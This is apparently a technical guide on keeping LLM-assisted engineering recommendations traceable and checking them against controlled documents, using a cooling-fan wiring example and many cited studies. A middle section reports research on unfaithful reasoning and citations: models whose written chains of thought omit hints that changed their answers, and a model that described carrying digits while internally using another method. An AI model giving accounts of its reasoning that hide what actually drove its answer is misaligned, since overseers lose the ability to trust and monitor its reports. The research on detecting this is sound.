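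Splitting a recommendation into claims takes some judgement. The single sentence "Use 20 AWG, which may carry 9 A" needs three lines, one each for the fan's current, the wire's limit and the wire's suitability for this installation, because each can be wrong separately.

### The record for the fan's wire

Here is a short record for the wiring example, with invented identifiers.

| Field | Entry |
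|---|---|
| Request | "Which wire gauge does the replacement cooling fan need? It draws 8 A." |
| Product baseline identifier | PB-12 |
| Model and prompt versions | Model version 4.2, prompt set 17, document index of 3 March |
| Settings | Lowest randomness, at most three passages |
| Passages retrieved | Wiring specification, revision C, table of limits: 20 AWG, 9 A. Status and effectivity: blank in the index |
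| Tool calls and results | One document search, no calculation |
| Claims | (1) The fan draws 8 A: from the request. (2) A 20 AWG wire may carry 9 A: revision C. (3) 20 AWG is suitable for this fan: from 1 and 2 |
| Checker verdicts | (1) Pass, agrees with the fan's data sheet. (2) Fail, revision C is not in force. (3) Fail, revision D permits 7 A |
| Reviewer's decision and reasons | Rejected. "Revision D allows only 7 A for bundled 20 AWG. Answer also ignores the breaker and the voltage drop." |
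| Change number | None |

An engineer can use this record to find what to repair. The blank status explains why the search did not exclude revision C. She can then check whether the index of 3 March contained revision D. If it did, the search returned the wrong passage and needs a filter on status. If it didn't, somebody failed to add the new revision, and a better search would not have helped.

A company should keep the record even when a reviewer rejects the recommendation. If it stores only accepted recommendations, it will not be able to tell later how often the LLM was wrong.

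### Three meanings of "traceable"

People who ask for "traceable" AI output may want any of three things. Provenance is a record of what went into the LLM, such as the passage from revision C. Justification is the evidence for each claim. Causal explanation is why the model produced this output and not another. For example, the LLM may have chosen 20 AWG because of the 9 A in the passage, or because 20 AWG is common in its training text.

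A company can audit provenance because ordinary software assembles the LLM's input and can save a copy, which an auditor then compares with the controlled document. To check justification, any competent engineer can read the claim and the document and judge whether the document supports the claim (the section on checking statements explains how). This judgment doesn't depend on how the LLM arrived at the claim.

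Causal explanation is much harder, because nobody can read the reason for an answer directly from the model's internal numbers. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) edit the prompt and measure whether the model's behaviour changes, because the true causes of that behaviour are usually unknown and there is nothing to check an explanation against. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a small random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30, which showed that the original names had caused most of the errors.

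An engineer could do something similar with the fan by removing the revision C passage and asking again thirty times. Such experiments are useful in an investigation, and Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of a full set at only one or two dollars. But they show which inputs affect the answer, not how the model computed it, and they require the same model to still be available. The researchers also warn that many of the explanations drawn from their experiments are probably incomplete or partly wrong. They also tested three tools that read a model's internal activity, and none helped an AI predictor forecast which edits would change the behaviour.

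Citations don't reliably solve this difficulty, because an LLM may cite a passage it didn't use. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) distinguishes a citation's correctness, meaning that the passage supports the statement, from its faithfulness, meaning that the statement depended on the passage. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) notes that a model can answer from its training and then add a plausible source.

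Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, measured how often a model moves its citation to a passage that repeats a few words of its answer. They had a small model answer questions from five passages, copied four words of its answer into a passage it had not cited, and ran the question again, leaving the passage that supported the answer in place. The citation moved to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of the claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for about 3% on a set based on other web pages. Three versions that other teams had trained further with rewards for correct answers did no better overall. The base model dates from 2024 and has 7 billion parameters, so current systems may have quite different rates.

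An unfaithful citation does no harm to the wire itself if the passage is in force and supports the claim. But it may cause harm when the passage is next revised, because if the LLM answered from its training, replacing the passage in the index may not change its answer.

### Whether the written reasoning can be trusted

Many current LLMs write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. For the fan, the chain of thought might include the statements that 20 AWG wire may carry 9 A and that the fan draws 8 A, leaving 1 A of margin. This reads like a causal explanation, and researchers have tested whether it is one, mostly by planting a hint in a question and looking for cases where the hint changes the answer. If the hint is missing from the reasoning in those cases, the reasoning omits something that determined the answer.

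*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the largest of these tests, put 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint to 12 models, in 41,832 runs. When a hint changed the answer, the worst model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning in 39.7% of cases and the best in 89.9%. Earlier tests found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers, so a company that saves only the final answer loses most of them. The exact rates are uncertain because three automatic methods of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

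Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) give some reason for optimism in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*. They tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, mostly on questions that each model could normally answer. Simple hints stated a wrong answer in the text around the question, while complex hints required the model to work it out, for example by arithmetic. They compared how often each model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint with how often it gave that answer when there was no hint. With simple hints, the first rate was higher for every model, by between 3 and 38 percentage points (the highest was GPT-5.5). With complex hints, the difference nearly vanished for most models, likely because a model that needs several steps to reach a result has to write them down.

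A voltage-drop calculation would therefore probably appear in the reasoning if the LLM did one. But many of the influences that should worry an engineer are simple. She may mention in her request that the stores have plenty of 20 AWG wire, and the LLM can recommend that wire because of her remark but give only electrical reasons for the choice.

Even when the reasoning leaves nothing out, a reader can't easily tell which parts of it mattered. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle et al., 2026) restarted small models' solutions to maths problems 50 times from every step, to measure how much each step changed the chance of reaching the same final answer. For the model studied most closely, only about 2% of steps changed that chance by more than 10 percentage points. In one solution, two steps used almost the same words to propose looking for a mistake, but one had no effect and the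 other raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to 94%. LLMs asked to identify the important steps did somewhat better than chance but far worse than the data allowed.

A correct answer doesn't show that the model's account of its reasoning is accurate either. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. An analysis of its internal activity showed that it partly relied on something like a lookup table for sums of that size. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one.

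Planted hints are artificial, and Barez and colleagues accept that such tests can overstate the problem. They still found that about 22% of 1,000 recent research papers on chain of thought relied on the reasoning text as a true account of the model's working. Among papers on autonomous systems, the figure was 14 out of 37. (An LLM did the classifying, so these figures are estimates.)

The record should include the LLM's stated reasoning, but reviewers should treat every statement in it as a claim to check, never as evidence. A reviewer can test a trace record by reading it without the reasoning. If the case for the decision becomes weaker, the record was using the LLM's claims as evidence. The reasoning is still worth keeping because it gives the reviewer specific things to look up and because an omission can be informative. If the reasoning never mentions the breaker, she has a good reason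 to check it, although she would have to check it even if it were mentioned.

### Links between requirements, design and tests

Long before LLMs, engineers used "traceability" to mean links from each requirement to the design items that meet it and the tests that verify it. For the fan, a requirement that limits the voltage drop to 1.0 V would link to the wiring drawing and to a voltage measurement. When the fan changes, an engineer follows the links to find the measurement she must repeat.

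LLMs can check existing links or propose missing ones. Each proposed link is itself a recommendation, so it needs its own trace record, though one record can cover the settings of a whole batch.

Niu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *TVR*, studied 2,132 links from a real automotive project. The requirements covered fault codes, which a car stores when a control unit stops receiving a message, for example. Two of the researchers checked every link by hand and found 219 invalid, about one in ten. The team then gave 13 LLMs the same task with only a short instruction. Claude 2 had the highest accuracy, 90.57%, but calling every link valid would have scored about 90%, and Claude 2 caught only 2.45% of the invalid links.

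TVR improves on this by finding similar pairs of requirements that people have already judged and adding three valid and three invalid examples to the prompt. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, accuracy rose to 98.87%, and the system caught 93% of the invalid links. When the researchers withheld all examples with the same wording pattern as the pair under test, accuracy fell only to 97.13%, but the system caught just 74.88% of the invalid links. At that rate, about 55 of the 219 invalid links would stay in the project.

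They also used TVR to look for missing links. Conventional filters first reduced the possible pairs to 1,919, partly by discarding pairs that had no message in common. The LLM proposed links for 502 of these, and the researchers confirmed 85.5% of them by hand. In all 73 errors, the LLM mistook a shared trigger condition for the message that mattered. This consistency is fairly helpful, since an engineer who understands one such error can search for the rest. But the study reports no check of the 1,417 pairs that the LLM rejected, so the 85.5% does not measure how many missing links it overlooked.

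The train manufacturer Alstom tried a similar task in rail signalling. In *LLM-based Coverage Analysis of Tests and Requirements*, Mariotti, Sarti and colleagues asked an LLM whether each of 34 tests covered each of 66 requirements, a total of 2,244 combinations. The project's validated table contained 178 real links. In ten identical runs, the LLM missed between 105 and 115 of them. Its accuracy was about 91%, while a program that always answered "not covered" would have scored 92%.

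The Alstom paper describes the share of missed links as low, about 5%, because it divides the number of missed links by all 2,244 pairs. An engineer who relies on the tool to find links should divide by the 178 actual links, which gives about 63%.

A longer prompt with worked examples reduced the misses to between 69 and 75, while false links rose from fewer than 100 to about 400. Accuracy fell to about 79% even though the tool had become better at finding real links. (Some of the "false" links may be real ones that the original reviewers overlooked, because the study used their table as the answer key.)

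| Test | Accuracy | Score for one fixed answer | Rarer cases found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niu and colleagues: Claude 2, instruction only | 90.57% | about 90% | 2.45% of invalid links |
| Niu and colleagues: TVR | 98.87% | about 90% | 93% of invalid links |
| Niu and colleagues: TVR, unfamiliar wording | 97.13% | about 90% | 75% of invalid links |
| Mariotti and colleagues: repeated runs | about 91% | 92% | about 37% of real links |
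| Mariotti and colleagues: prompt with examples | about 79% | 92% | about 60% of real links |

When only a few items are wrong, or only a few pairs belong together, accuracy mostly measures performance on the easy majority. The models Niu and colleagues tested are at least two years old, and newer ones may well do better. A buyer should still ask a vendor what share of the rare cases the tool finds and how many false alarms it raises.

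### How the records go wrong

The most common failure is probably that an engineer copies an answer from a chat window into a change request without the record of how it was produced. A rule against this will do little if following it takes ten extra minutes. A button that sends the answer and the record together works better. The company can then compare the LLM's usage logs with recent change requests to see how many engineers still paste answers by hand.

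Rerunning a recorded request may not reproduce the original output. In Alstom's ten identical runs, the LLM found between 63 and 73 of the real links. An investigator who reruns an old request may therefore get a better answer than the engineer did and wrongly conclude that the engineer misread the output. To prevent this, the record has to contain the original output as well as the information needed to rerun the request. Reproducing an output after the model changes is harder still, and the later section on drift covers it. The Alstom paper doesn't name the LLM or give its settings, so nobody outside the company can repeat its test.

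LLM-written text that isn't marked is hard to find later if it turns out to be faulty. In *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs*, Seres (2025) argues that a project under DO-178C needs full traceability of AI-generated material and has to track whether somebody has reviewed it. His employer sells software for this purpose, but his example is convincing. In it, an LLM writes a test for a function that converts a sensor reading into a temperature. The test gets its expected value by calling the same function, so it can never fail. A team that discovers one such test will want to find every other test from the same model and prompt. If each test is marked with its model and prompt, the team can search a database instead of rereading the whole test suite.

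The mark identifying text as LLM-generated should be a field in the engineering database, because a sentence such as "drafted with AI" is lost when someone copies only the paragraph below it. The field should include the trace record number and the review status. The status changes when an engineer verifies the text, but the record of its origin should stay even after heavy editing, because an edited paragraph can still contain an unverified number.

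Unmarked AI-written text can also be cited later as a source. Suppose an LLM summarises revision C of a specification, and the 9 A limit from that revision ends up in a design note. A year later, a search returns the note, and another LLM cites it alongside the old specification. The reviewer sees two documents that agree, although the note only repeats the specification. To prevent this, the company should keep AI-written text out of the document index until a person has verified it against a controlled document.

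## Checking statements against controlled documents

The LLM's citation of revision C is genuine, but its recommendation of 20 AWG wire is wrong, so looking up the source is only part of checking a recommendation. A controlled document is one the company has approved, numbered and released. It supports a statement only if it applies to the product, contains the cited words and means what the LLM claims.

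### The check in order

1. Limit the search to released documents.
2. Remove revisions that don't apply to this product, using revision status and effectivity, and only then search by meaning.
3. Split the LLM's answer into single claims.
4. Look up each cited clause and confirm that it exists and reads as quoted.
5. Test whether the passage supports the claim under the conditions of the request.
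6. Withhold every claim that still lacks support.

Limiting the search to released documents keeps out drafts, emails, supplier brochures and earlier LLM summaries. The document register lists every controlled document and its current revision. It is the authority on what is released, so the index should copy each document's status from it. *VersionRAG* (Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst, 2025) describes a system in which an LLM instead reads the title and version from a document's first pages. This is reasonable for public software manuals, but a register is a better source for a company that has one.

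The filter on revision and effectivity has to come before the search by meaning, because that search can't distinguish between revisions. It converts each passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning and returns the passages closest to the question. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that if an amendment changes a period from 30 days to 60, the old and new clauses are almost equally close to a question about the period.

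Huwiler and colleagues measured the effect with documents about open-source software. Ordinary retrieval led to the right answer on 11 of 20 questions about a named version, while their version-aware retrieval did so on all 20. The difference is large, but the test is small, and naming the version in each question made the filter easy to apply. An engineer who asks about the fan will name an aircraft instead, so the software has to work out from the effectivity records which revision applies, and it may not be the newest. For example, if a pump changes from train 41 onwards, a question about train 12 needs the old drawing.

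Exact filters also help when names are similar. In *A Retrieval-Augmented Generation System for Automated Functional Safety Analysis*, Hammad, Moro and Taher (2026) asked an LLM which modules depend on one another in AUTOSAR, a standard software platform for cars. They tested 15 modules, whose specifications document 95 dependencies.

| Set-up | Correct | Missed | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM without documents | 33 | 62 | 89 |
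| Search by meaning | 41 | 54 | 0 |
| Exact filter on module name, then content check | 95 | 0 | 0 |

Search by meaning often returned passages about a similarly named module, such as CanIf in place of Can. The comparison between the set-ups is more informative than the perfect score, which is weak evidence about the platform's other 113 modules because the researchers picked the 15 themselves and wrote explicit rules to capture two of the dependencies.

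When the software splits an answer into claims, each claim has to keep its conditions. "A 20 AWG wire may carry 9 A" and "a 20 AWG wire in a bundle may carry 9 A" are different claims, and a passage can support one without supporting the other.

An ordinary program can do the exact lookup. It takes the document number, revision and clause from the citation, fetches that clause from the controlled copy and compares it with the quoted words. This catches an invented clause 9.4 every time if the LLM must quote its source word for word. Hammad and colleagues use a looser check. After the LLM lists a dependency, a program searches the specifications for a function name, a file inclusion or an interface statement that connects the two modules. If it finds none, the system refuses the analysis, as it did for 12 of 47 requests in exploratory tests.

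Hammad and colleagues' program will miss dependencies that the specifications leave implicit, such as two modules sharing memory. They accept this because they consider false dependencies worse than missed ones in safety work. That is debatable, since a reviewer can strike out a false dependency but can't see a missing one.

Testing for support requires judgement. A table that gives the torque for a dry bolt doesn't support a claim about a lubricated one, even if the bolt size, the number and the clause all match. The tester, whether a person or a program, needs the conditions of the request in writing (bundled or single, dry or lubricated, the temperature range) and has to find each of them in the passage or its notes. Comparisons that require arithmetic should be calculated, as the next section describes.

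The last step is to withhold unsupported claims and any conclusions that depend on them. The system should still show the reviewer what it withheld and where it searched, because a silent deletion could remove a valid warning. In *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support*, Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues (2026) propose a similar but still untested system for medical devices. It would store each safety statement with its sources, assumptions and review status, and flag weak support for an expert. They also reviewed 90 papers on LLMs in safety engineering and found that 38 relied mainly on prompts, without substantial retrieval, so the statements those tools produce have no retrieved source to check.

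If too little remains after this step, the system should abstain. The section on scope reports how well LLMs abstain with aircraft wiring.

### Applying the check to revision C

In the trace record for the fan's wire, the status of revision C is blank. A filter that excludes superseded documents accepts revision C, because nothing marks it as superseded. A filter that includes only released documents effective for this aircraft rejects it. The two filters give the same results when the index is complete, so a company should test its filter with some fields left empty.

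If revision C gets through, the exact lookup passes because the archive copy contains the clause and the 9 A. A test of whether the passage supports the claim may also pass. The error appears only when a program compares the cited revision with the register and finds that revision D has replaced revision C. The lookup therefore has to return the revision's status as well as its text.

The system then searches revision D and, as the trace record shows, upholds the claim about the fan's current and rejects the other two. It should report exactly those verdicts and not silently substitute 18 AWG, which may carry 10 A under revision D, because nobody has checked that new recommendation for voltage drop.

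The check can't detect the problem with the 5 A breaker, because the answer contains no claim about the breaker. Source checks only test the statements in an answer, so finding omissions requires other methods.

### How retrieval fails with the right documents

Even an index that contains only applicable revisions can give the LLM the wrong evidence, because converting documents to plain text can corrupt their contents. The conversion damages tables most. A table of wire limits can become a string of numbers that doesn't show which column was for bundled wires, and a figure may be lost.

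In *MCERF*, Naghavi Khanghah, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5-mini to quote rules from a student racing rulebook, given the rule number. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match of words, it scored 0.14 with retrieved short text passages and 0.93 with whole pages retrieved as images. The pages kept their layout but were also longer than the passages, so layout may not explain the whole difference.

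Splitting a document can also separate a rule from its exception. If clause 5.2 sets a limit and clause 5.9 lifts it for emergency circuits, a search may return only 5.2, and the LLM then applies the limit to an emergency circuit while citing the clause correctly. The index should record which clauses refer to one another so that the search can fetch them together. *RuleWeaver* (2026), a benchmark on applying rules to described situations, scores correct citation format separately from the handling of exceptions and conflicts. A company's own tests should do the same, because an answer can have correct citations and still get the rule wrong.

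Definitions cause a similar problem. A specification might define a bundle in clause 3 as four or more wires tied together but give the limits in clause 8. An LLM that receives only clause 8 will probably use the everyday meaning of "bundle" and may apply the bundle limit to two wires tied together. The remedy is to send each passage with the definitions of any defined terms it uses.

If the right passage is missing, the LLM may answer from its training, which works badly for engineering rules. Without the rulebook, the GPT-5 model that Naghavi Khanghah and colleagues tested scored 0.05 at quoting rules. An answer that mixes one remembered number with four retrieved ones is hard to catch by reading, since most of it is correct. A tester can check for this by removing the relevant passage and asking again. If the LLM still gives a limit, it did not get that limit from the company's documents.

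A company can avoid some of these failures by giving the LLM the whole applicable document. In an earlier test with the same rulebook, GPT-4o scored 0.88 at quoting rules when it had all 140 pages and 0.19 when it had only retrieved passages. Providing the full text can cost up to 25 times as much per question. That is often acceptable for one wiring specification, but not for a library of thousands of documents.

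### Methods for catching unsupported statements

Five automatic methods are in common use. They measure different things, and each has a blind spot.

| Method | What it measures | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment test | Whether a given passage supports a claim | A passage that does not apply |
| Agreement across repeated answers | How often the LLM gives the same answer | An error in every answer |
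| Semantic entropy | How widely the meanings of the answers vary | An error in every answer |
| Chain-of-verification | Whether the LLM gives the same facts when asked separately | A false fact that it gives both times |
| Second LLM as judge | Whether another model finds a fault | An error that both models make |

In an entailment test, a classifier compares a claim with a passage and returns "supports", "contradicts" or "neither". For the claim that a 20 AWG wire in a bundle may carry 9 A, it should return "contradicts" when given revision D. It may return "supports" when given revision C, because it does not check whether the passage is current. Before relying on such a classifier, a company should try it on almost-correct claims from its own work, such as a limit in the wrong unit.

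For a test of agreement, software puts the same question to the LLM several times and compares the answers. Counting identical wording would be misleading, since "use 20 AWG" and "a 20-gauge wire will do" are the same recommendation. Semantic entropy solves this by first grouping answers that mean the same, usually by testing whether each entails the other. It then measures how widely the answers spread over the groups:

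H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, and the sum runs over all groups. Suppose the LLM answers the fan question ten times without documents. Six answers recommend 20 AWG, three 18 AWG and one 22 AWG. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and H is about 1.3 bits. H would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning and about 3.3 bits if all ten differed. A value of 1.3 means that the LLM has no stable answer.

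Now suppose the search supplies the outdated passage from revision C, and all ten answers recommend 20 AWG. The recommendation is wrong, but semantic entropy falls to 0, the best possible value, because the answers all agree.

Two imaginary LLMs, each wrong on 10% of questions, illustrate the reason. One makes random errors, so each answer it gives to any question has a 10% chance of being wrong. If it answers five times and the majority decides, the error rate falls to about 0.9%. The other always gives the same wrong answers to the same 10% of questions. Its majority answer is still wrong 10% of the time, and its answers to a question never vary. A single run through a test set would give both LLMs about the same score.

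Real models make both kinds of error. In the experiment by Karvonen and colleagues described earlier, Gemma-3-27B made the same mistake in most of its responses, so a majority vote would almost always have confirmed it. Naghavi Khanghah and colleagues ran retrieval and answering five times for each question and had another LLM combine the results without seeing the question. This did not beat a single pass on any of the six tasks, and the score for quoting rules fell from 0.93 to 0.71. They ran each set-up only once, so small differences mean little, but that drop is large. Perhaps the combining LLM reworded text that had to stay verbatim.

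*Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Joseph, 2025) describes chain-of-verification, in which the LLM drafts an answer, writes a question about each important fact, answers those questions independently and corrects the draft. For the fan, one question would be how much current a bundled 20 AWG wire may carry. Checking each fact separately can expose an error that is easy to miss in a long answer. But Joseph notes that if the LLM has no documents to consult, it may confirm its own mistake.

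A second LLM can act as a judge that reads the request, the evidence and the answer and reports faults. If it sees only the answer and the passage from revision C, it cannot detect that revision D exists. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that giving the judge requirements sorted by type reduced false alarms. A general list of defect types worked less well. In one test, it raised the share of defects found by 7.7 percentage points but the false-alarm rate by 19. For the fan, "the cited revision must be in force for this aircraft" is therefore a better instruction than "look for outdated sources and other common errors".

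The same study advises against acting on a score alone. Revision after only a score improved answers by 0.036 on the study's scale, compared with 0.059 when there was no report. A score of 6 out of 10 doesn't identify what to repair. Some of the study's figures come from a single run.

Two models can share an error. If both receive the same outdated passage, both will probably rely on it. Their training texts also overlap, so both may have learned the same superseded limit or rule of thumb that fails in a bundle. Suppose each model is wrong on 10 of 100 questions. If their errors are independent, they will both be wrong on about one question, and comparing their answers will expose about nine of the first model's ten errors. If they share eight errors, the comparison will expose only two. A company can measure the overlap by giving both models questions with known answers and counting the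 ones both get wrong.

An LLM that grades answers needs checking as well. For *RuleWeaver*, a person rescored 48 GPT-5.5 answers, 12 from each quarter of the score range, without seeing the LLM grader's scores. Two people did the same for four other models. A company's own engineers could follow this procedure in a few days.

All five methods help find answers to investigate, because disagreement, high entropy or an objection from the judge is a good reason to look more closely. But agreement is never a sufficient reason to release a recommendation.

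### How well current models read engineering rules

Most published tests give the LLM one document, or a fixed collection, and ask questions about it. They measure how well the LLM reads the text but not whether it chooses the right revision, which was the error in the fan recommendation.

DesignQA (Doris et al., 2024) was an early test of this kind. Its 1,449 questions are based on the Formula SAE rulebook, which governs student-built race cars, and on one team's design data. The best model at the time was GPT-4o, given the whole rulebook. Naghavi Khanghah et al. have since tested GPT-5-mini, but no DesignQA scores seem to be available for models released in 2026.

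| Task | GPT-4o, whole rulebook | GPT-5-mini, no rulebook | GPT-5-mini, text passages | GPT-5-mini, page images | Best variant with page images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quote a rule from its number | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| List all rules on a topic | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Name a highlighted part | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Say whether a part appears in an image | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
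| Judge whether a drawing complies with a rule | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Judge whether a performance result complies | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.94 |

The first three tasks use scores for overlap with the correct answer. The others are yes-or-no questions, on which guessing scores 0.50.

Quoting a known rule is nearly solved when retrieval works. Listing all the rules on a topic is much harder and matters more for safety, because a missing rule is an omitted constraint. The best system also misjudges almost one drawing in five. The tasks of naming and spotting parts mostly measure image recognition, since GPT-5-mini did almost as well on them without the rulebook.

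Naghavi Khanghah and colleagues report an average of 0.793, but they calculate it using the best variant for each task. Their basic system with page images averages 0.75, only slightly above the 0.72 for the older GPT-4o given the whole rulebook.

*GEMS-RAG* (2026) compares newer models on engineering standards. The set-up with Claude Fable 5 had the highest provisional score of the twelve tested. GPT-5.6 helped to build the test and grade the answers, so the ranking depends partly on one LLM's judgement of others.

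In the most demanding recent test, LLMs look for faults in standards themselves. *Benchmarking and Enhancing LLMs for Rule-Intensive Review of National Standard Documents* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents this test, GB/T-Bench, which has 7,306 errors of 25 types planted in 488 Chinese national standards, about 15 in each. An LLM reads a whole standard and has to give the location, category and exact type of every error. The overall score in the table combines the errors found with penalties for missed errors and false alarms.

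| Reviewer | Errors found | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts and three trained graduate students | 83% | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 52% | 0.33 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 50% | 0.32 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 40% | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29% | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 51% | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.5 in a system of specialised agents | 73% | 0.51 |

Detection rates differed greatly by type of error. GPT-5.5 found 82% of scope errors, such as a clause that goes beyond what the standard claims to cover, but only 19% of errors in the use of defined terms. No model found more than 26% of the errors in defined terms. The best model for detecting incorrect words of obligation, such as "should" where the standard needs "shall", found about 42% of them. These weaknesses are worrying for compliance work, where an answer often depends on a definition several pages away or on whether a requirement is mandatory.

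The system of specialised agents combines an LLM that reads the whole document with agents for particular kinds of error and simple rule-based scanners. When the researchers removed the whole-document reader, the share of errors the system found fell to about 42%, less than GPT-5.5 found alone. This is further evidence that an LLM needs the surrounding document.

GB/T-Bench is large, and human annotators agreed closely when they classified a sample of its errors. But its planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, and the human reviewers and the models worked on different samples of documents. The scoring also barely penalizes false alarms. A hundred false alarms in one standard lower its score by only 7.5%, and the main results leave out how many each model raised. An engineer who had to read a hundred false alarms to find eleven real errors would soon stop using the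 tool. The exact-match rule, however, makes the models look worse than they are, because they often found the right section but gave the wrong type of error, and a reviewer would still benefit from being sent to that section.

Joseph's CoVe-RAG+ applies chain-of-verification to engineering design documents. It retrieves documents, drafts an answer and checks each claim against the documents. It searches again if its confidence is low and flags claims it can't verify. The design is sensible and close to the steps described above, but the evaluation is weak.

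| System | Precision | Recall | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-verification alone | 0.36 | 0.38 | 55.9 |
| Retrieval alone | 0.40 | 0.46 | 60.8 |
| CoVe-RAG+ | 0.48 | 0.50 | 71.4 |

FActScore splits an answer into small facts and measures how many a source supports. The abstract claims a 28% improvement in factual accuracy over both retrieval alone and chain-of-verification alone, but that figure matches only the rise in FActScore over chain-of-verification. The rise over retrieval is about 17%. The conclusion gives 28% as the improvement in precision, which doesn't match the table either. The paper doesn't give the number of questions behind these scores.

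By the paper's own measure, fewer than half of the facts in the output were correct (a precision of 0.48). Yet five experienced engineers gave 100 answers an average of 4.6 out of 5 for factual accuracy. These results are hard to reconcile, though the engineers may have been swayed by how well the answers read and by the neat verification reports that came with them.

CoVe-RAG+ also ranks recent documents higher instead of excluding superseded ones. Joseph analyzed its wrong outputs and attributed 8% of the mistakes to outdated standards. A filter on revision status might have prevented these mistakes.

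In research on building codes, by contrast, software translates each regulation once into a program that then checks designs. *Reinforcement learning to improve large language model-based automated code compliance systems* (Shi, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work, including a system without an LLM that performed well on a single chapter of a 2009 building code. It found 98.7% of the violations, and 87.6% of its reports were correct.

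Shi and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, a small LLM, to turn Singapore's building regulations into outlines of checking programs. They first trained it on examples, then used a second round of training to reward outlines that resembled the correct ones. The second round reduced the differences from the correct outlines by up to 41% on one measure and 21% on another. They report that the model outperformed leading general-purpose LLMs, which received only a few examples in the prompt.

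That comparison favours the small model, because the scoring rewards the names and structure this project uses, and the small model had trained on 664 examples of them. Some of the 68 test cases also share regulation texts or outlines with the training set. More importantly, an outline contains the names of functions and their inputs but not the code inside them. It may include a function that checks the width of an escape route but omit the minimum width, so the test can't show whether the model read the limit correctly. Rule experts and programmers still have to add that number from the regulation.

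## Checking constraints with rules, solvers and calculations

The wiring specification does not give the voltage drop in the new fan's wire, which has to be calculated from the fan's current and the wire's length. An LLM can often do this correctly, but an ordinary program does the calculation the same way every time, and an engineer can inspect and test the program before anyone uses it.

Lecomte and Germain (2026), in *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language*, sum up the resulting arrangement as "AI proposes, the formal oracle disposes, the human confirms". The oracle is a deterministic checker. For the fan, the arrangement has five steps:

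1. The LLM enters its proposal in a form, for example "gauge: 20", instead of writing a paragraph.
2. Software adds the other values from controlled data, such as the wire's length and the current limit.
3. The checker applies every encoded rule and returns pass, fail or not applicable for each.
4. If a rule fails, the LLM may receive the reason and propose something else.
5. An engineer confirms the result and considers whatever the rules don't cover.

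The second step is easy to get wrong. If the LLM supplies both the wire gauge and the current limit, it will use the 9 A limit from revision C, and the checker will pass the wire against that limit.

A rule applies to the design whether or not the LLM mentioned the rule's subject. A rule about circuit breakers will therefore flag the fan's 5 A breaker, which checking the answer's sources could not do.

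### From lookup to simulation

The simplest checkers test only the form of an LLM's output. A schema lists the fields that a record must contain and the values each may take, and an identifier lookup confirms that a part number exists. Software can enforce a schema while the LLM is writing by blocking any text that would break the format. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026) did this for written policies about who may use which data, and the share of outputs that its software could process rose from 95.5% to 100%. A schema can still accept a wire size that is wrong for the circuit, because 20 AWG and 18 AWG are both valid entries.

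Checks on units and ranges catch a wire length entered as 4,000 m instead of 4,000 mm. They can also expose mistakes in the source text. A US rule on wiring in vessels, published in the eCFR (the online Code of Federal Regulations), provides a table of wire sizes and a formula for other cases. The formula's constant for copper is printed as 10.75 for lengths in feet and 3.28 for lengths in metres, but converting from feet to metres gives a metric constant of about 35.3. For 20 A over 18.3 m on a 12 V circuit, the table requires 6 AWG, while the formula with the printed metric constant gives about 16 AWG, a far thinner wire. A programmer who encoded the formula as printed would copy the error unless she compared its results with the table.

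An engineering formula checks one design at a time. A rule engine stores many rules separately from the program and applies each one to every item it concerns. Some rules need several steps. Xiao, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Geometry-Intensive Compliance Checking in BIM*, give the example of a building's exit doors, whose required width depends on the number of occupants, which depends on the rooms' sizes and the building's use. They argue that fixed rule templates handle such chains badly, and they use LLM agents to follow them instead. Their system answered 84.3% of 679 fire-safety questions correctly. That is useful for a first check, but a company that needs dependable results should encode the steps as rules.

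A constraint solver goes further and searches for a design. It receives a set of constraints with some values left open. The set is satisfiable if some choice of those values meets all the constraints at once, and unsatisfiable otherwise. An LLM is a poor substitute for a solver. *Know Your Limits*, a 2026 study of legal texts, compared LLMs' answers from reasoning over formal versions of the texts with those of Z3, a widely used solver. The answers differed, and Z3 more often found that the text did not settle the question.

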